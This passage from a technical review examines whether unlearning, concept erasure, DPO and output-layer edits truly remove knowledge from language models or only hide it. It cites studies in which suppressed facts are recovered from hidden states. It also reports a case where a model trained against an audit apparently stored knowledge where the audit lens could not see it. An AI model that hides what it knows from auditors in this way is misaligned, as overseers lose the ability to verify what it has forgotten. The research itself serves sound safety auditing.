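Two groups can differ greatly even when their averages are equal. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 when a concept is absent, and when the concept is present, it is −1 in 90% of cases and 9 in the rest. Both averages are 0, so LEACE would change nothing. But in 90% of comparisons between the two kinds of case, the one without the concept has the higher value. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that ranking measures can still detect a difference when the averages are equal. In this example, a nonlinear classifier could separate the two kinds of case without error. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues suspect that no practical edit can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information.

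The averages can also match overall but differ within groups. In one test, the LEACE researchers removed gender from the vectors that BERT computes for short biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict gender only at chance level. The edit lowered a profession classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between how often the classifier recognized women's and men's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted that classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, reversing about two thirds of the reduction.

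The gap doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem compares all women with all men, while the gap compares women and men in the same profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes this overall guarantee from a stricter condition that must hold within each group.

LEACE edits hidden states and leaves W unchanged. Applied only to the final hidden state, it would amount to an output edit plus a constant shift in the logits, and the earlier layers would still compute the concept. The researchers therefore also applied it before every layer, to remove information about parts of speech. In LLaMA-7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions had no measurable effect. In Pythia-12B, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than predicting tokens from their frequency alone (2.66). Removing information that the layers rely on can greatly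 increase the loss, and an output edit avoids much of that increase because it leaves the layers alone.

### Training and editing inside the layers

Changing the layers does not guarantee removal either. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two continuations. They first identified neurons in GPT-2 Medium that promote toxic tokens. They then trained the model with DPO on about 6,000 pairs of texts, and its toxicity score on provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

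The training had changed weights throughout the model, but only slightly. Every set of weights, including those of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. Together, the small changes shifted the hidden states so that the toxic neurons became less active. Changing the weights of just seven neurons returned toxicity to 0.458 and left perplexity the same, so the model had kept its ability to produce toxic text.

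They also tried subtracting a fixed vector from the last layer's hidden state, without any training. This lowered toxicity to 0.245, achieving 85% of DPO's reduction at about the same perplexity. Apart from its effect on the normalization scale, this shift works like the soft blacklist that Han and colleagues tested, so a good toxicity score on these prompts requires little change to the model's computation.

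Facts can also survive targeted edits. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tried to delete 587 facts from the language model GPT-J, one at a time, using two popular methods that rewrite feed-forward weights in one or a few layers. They checked that each edit worked on the original prompt, and they counted a fact as recovered if the answer was among 20 candidates.

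With one editing method, reading the intermediate layers recovered 38% of the facts, and rephrasing the prompt recovered 29%. These rates count a fact as recovered if it appears in a list of 20 candidates, which will sometimes include the right answer by luck, especially when the answer is a country or a language. But with only one candidate, reading the intermediate layers still recovered 18% of the facts.

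Patil and colleagues then extended the edit to make readings from the intermediate layers uninformative too. This cut recovery from those layers to 2.4%, but rephrased prompts still recovered 28%. Their edits at least disturbed the layers where the facts appeared, whereas an edit to W would leave every fact as readable there as before.

### What audits of unlearned models find

Unlearning methods train a finished model to lose particular knowledge while keeping the rest. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, express the gap between output and hidden state as a theorem. They measure how sensitive W is to a direction v by

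Δ(v) = the smallest possible value, over all numbers λ, of maxₜ |wₜ · v − λ|.

λ allows for a uniform shift in the logits, which does not change the softmax output. In the four-token model, Δ is 3 for the first direction and 0.5 for the third, and removing the third direction lowers its Δ to 0.

Let S be the sensitive information and μ_S the average coordinate along v for each value of S. The information about S in the next token is at most Δ(v)² Var(μ_S). The information about S in the hidden state is at least

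½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²),

where τ² is the variance of random variation along v, and N(μ_S) measures how widely μ_S varies (for a normal distribution, it is the variance). Only the first limit depends on W. If μ_S is normal with variance 3 and τ² is 1, the state contains at least one bit about S even when the next token contains nothing.

The theorem assumes that the rest of the hidden state is independent of both S and the context. Language models are far from meeting this assumption, since their whole hidden state depends on the context. The theorem shows only that complete hiding is possible, and Gonen and Goldberg's results suggest that after an edit along one direction, the behavior will usually still show through others.

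Image classifiers offer a simple test because their last linear layer does the same job as W. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested four unlearning methods on a network that sorts pictures into ten classes. The unlearned networks recognized at most 0.02% of pictures from the forgotten class. With a new last layer, trained on the original labels, they recognized 70% to 83%. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that another method left 0% accuracy at the output but about 75% from a linear probe. Features learned from other classes can help recognize a new one, so these figures need to be compared with those from a network that never saw the forgotten class.

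Three unlearning methods cut language models' word-for-word reproduction of news articles from a score of 56.3 to 0.3 or less. Reisizadeh and colleagues then trained a new output matrix for each layer, starting from the model's own W, and these matrices recovered much of the text from the hidden states. In one example where the correct answer was 2005, three unlearned models gave other years, but the matrix for a layer near the end still produced 2005.

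These matrices may have learned some of the answers themselves. The researchers trained them on 80% of the forgotten material and tested them on the rest. In TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, the 400 questions are about only 20 authors, so the training questions can give clues to the test answers.

The unlearning score in Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, avoids this problem because it needs no training. It uses three models: the original, the unlearned one, and one that never saw the forgotten data. The procedure for each layer is:

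1. Insert the hidden states of the model that never saw the data into the original model, and measure how far the log-probability of the correct answer falls. Call this drop D₁.
2. Do the same with the hidden states of the unlearned model, and call the drop D₂.
3. Compute D₂/D₁, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

The final score averages these ratios, giving more weight to layers with a larger D₁. A score of 1 means the unlearned states are as unhelpful as those of a model that never saw the data. In one check, a Llama model that had seen half the data scored 0.496. The score also separated 30 models that had seen the data from 30 that had not, with an accuracy measure of 0.971, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A version of the logit lens reached 0.927, and a common measure of text overlap reached 0.722.

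An output edit with separate matrices would score exactly 0 because its hidden states are identical to the original model's. Inserting them changes nothing, so D₂ is always zero.

### Does leftover knowledge predict recovery?

A trace in the hidden states matters more if it makes the behavior easier to bring back. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) audited 398 public models, each modified by one of eight unlearning methods on TOFU. All eight methods change weights before W. For questions that a model no longer answered, they used the Jacobian lens to check whether words linked to the forgotten author still appeared among the top ten tokens in the middle and later layers. They scaled the result so that 0 matches a model not trained on the forgotten authors and 1 matches the original model.

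The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the unlearned models showed more access than the model that never saw the data. Among those trained with negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains a model against the unwanted answers, only 46% did, and the median was 0. At least by this measure, unlearning did much more in some models than hide what they had learned.

Song and colleagues then briefly retrained a sample of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with higher scores recovered in fewer training steps (a rank correlation of −0.70) and recovered somewhat more facts (0.35). Among models that had passed the usual output tests, the correlation between score and amount recovered was only 0.18. The audit predicted which facts would return at close to chance level, so it is more useful for comparing models than for certifying that a particular fact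 is gone.

When a model was trained to pass the audit, raising the penalty for a high score lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.55 but increased the share of facts that returned after retraining from 28% to 39%. The score from Lee, Kim and Jo hardly changed. The model had apparently learned to store the knowledge where the lens couldn't detect it.

Reisizadeh and colleagues had more success with a method that trains the model against probes at several layers. On news articles, its score for word-for-word reproduction after retraining was 26.8, compared with 41.3 for a method designed to resist retraining. That is a reduction of 35%, although the paper gives 61%. On TOFU, the probe-based method and NPO both scored 20.4 after retraining. The probe-based method may have done better on news because its objective uses the best available probe for the current model, which can detect information that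 a single fixed lens would miss.

### Training a new model on the suppressed outputs

Two models can have almost the same outputs and still differ in how easily a behavior comes back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with small models of 100 million parameters. One had learned English and Korean, and another, which they call the oracle, had learned only English. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's predictions until the two almost agreed. They also trained a randomly initialized model to imitate the oracle.

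All three models now behaved alike. But when the researchers trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. The same happened when the unwanted skill was multiplication and division. Since the imitators had the same teacher, the difference must come from what remained in the old weights.

The oracle is usually unavailable because building it requires filtering the whole training set. Lee, Foote and colleagues instead used models that had gone through ordinary unlearning, which suppressed the skill but left it easy to relearn. They then trained new models on these models' outputs, a process called distillation. The new models resisted relearning much better than the unlearned ones, in some cases nearly as well as the oracle. A new model learns only from the unlearned model's predictions, so it doesn't pick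 up knowledge that has no effect on them.

Training a new model from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, mixes the suppressed model's weights θ with random noise N,

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN,

and then trains the result to imitate the suppressed model. A larger α destroys more of the old weights, which makes relearning harder but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained on filtered data with 60% to 80% of the computing.

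UNDO's gains were less clear on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, it slowed relearning but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee, Foote and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much text as the original training.

Distillation could in principle bring an output edit closer to removing a behavior. If the edit removes a direction completely, a new model trained to imitate the edited one cannot learn that direction's effect on the logits from it, but if the edit only damps the direction, the new model will learn a weaker version of the effect. The teachers in these experiments all had their earlier layers retrained, so it is unclear whether distillation would work as well after an output edit.

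### When hiding is enough

Hiding a behavior may be all a developer needs. If users can only send prompts and read the replies, they can't probe the hidden states, restore the old matrix or retrain the model. The tests above that use other wordings and languages then matter most. The 29% that Patil and colleagues recovered with rephrased prompts would be far too much for private data, but it might be tolerable for a verbal habit.

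Removing some behaviors would be a mistake. *HeadEdit* targets refusals of harmless requests, but the model still has to refuse dangerous ones, so it needs to keep whatever it uses to refuse. He and colleagues often found that the final hidden state already contains the information needed for the right decision. In those cases, the error comes partly from how W converts the state into logits, so correcting the output is a reasonable repair. Their edit raised accuracy in all nine combinations of three models and three tasks. Qwen3-4B, for example, kept 47.1% of its correct answers after a user's objection or false hint, up from 37.8%.

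*HeadEdit* also never overwrites the stored matrix, so a developer can switch it off at any time. Because an output edit leaves the hidden states unchanged, a monitor can still read them. The classifier that Singh and colleagues used to decide when to apply their edit depends on those states. Erasing the difference between toxic and harmless contexts from them would also disable the classifier.

These advantages disappear when a company publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then replace or retrain the output matrix. Hiding a behavior is also not enough if the law requires a company to delete someone's personal data, or if the harm comes from a model's decision rather than its words. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a system that screens job applications. Even if it never mentions gender, it can favor men by relying on other words associated with them.
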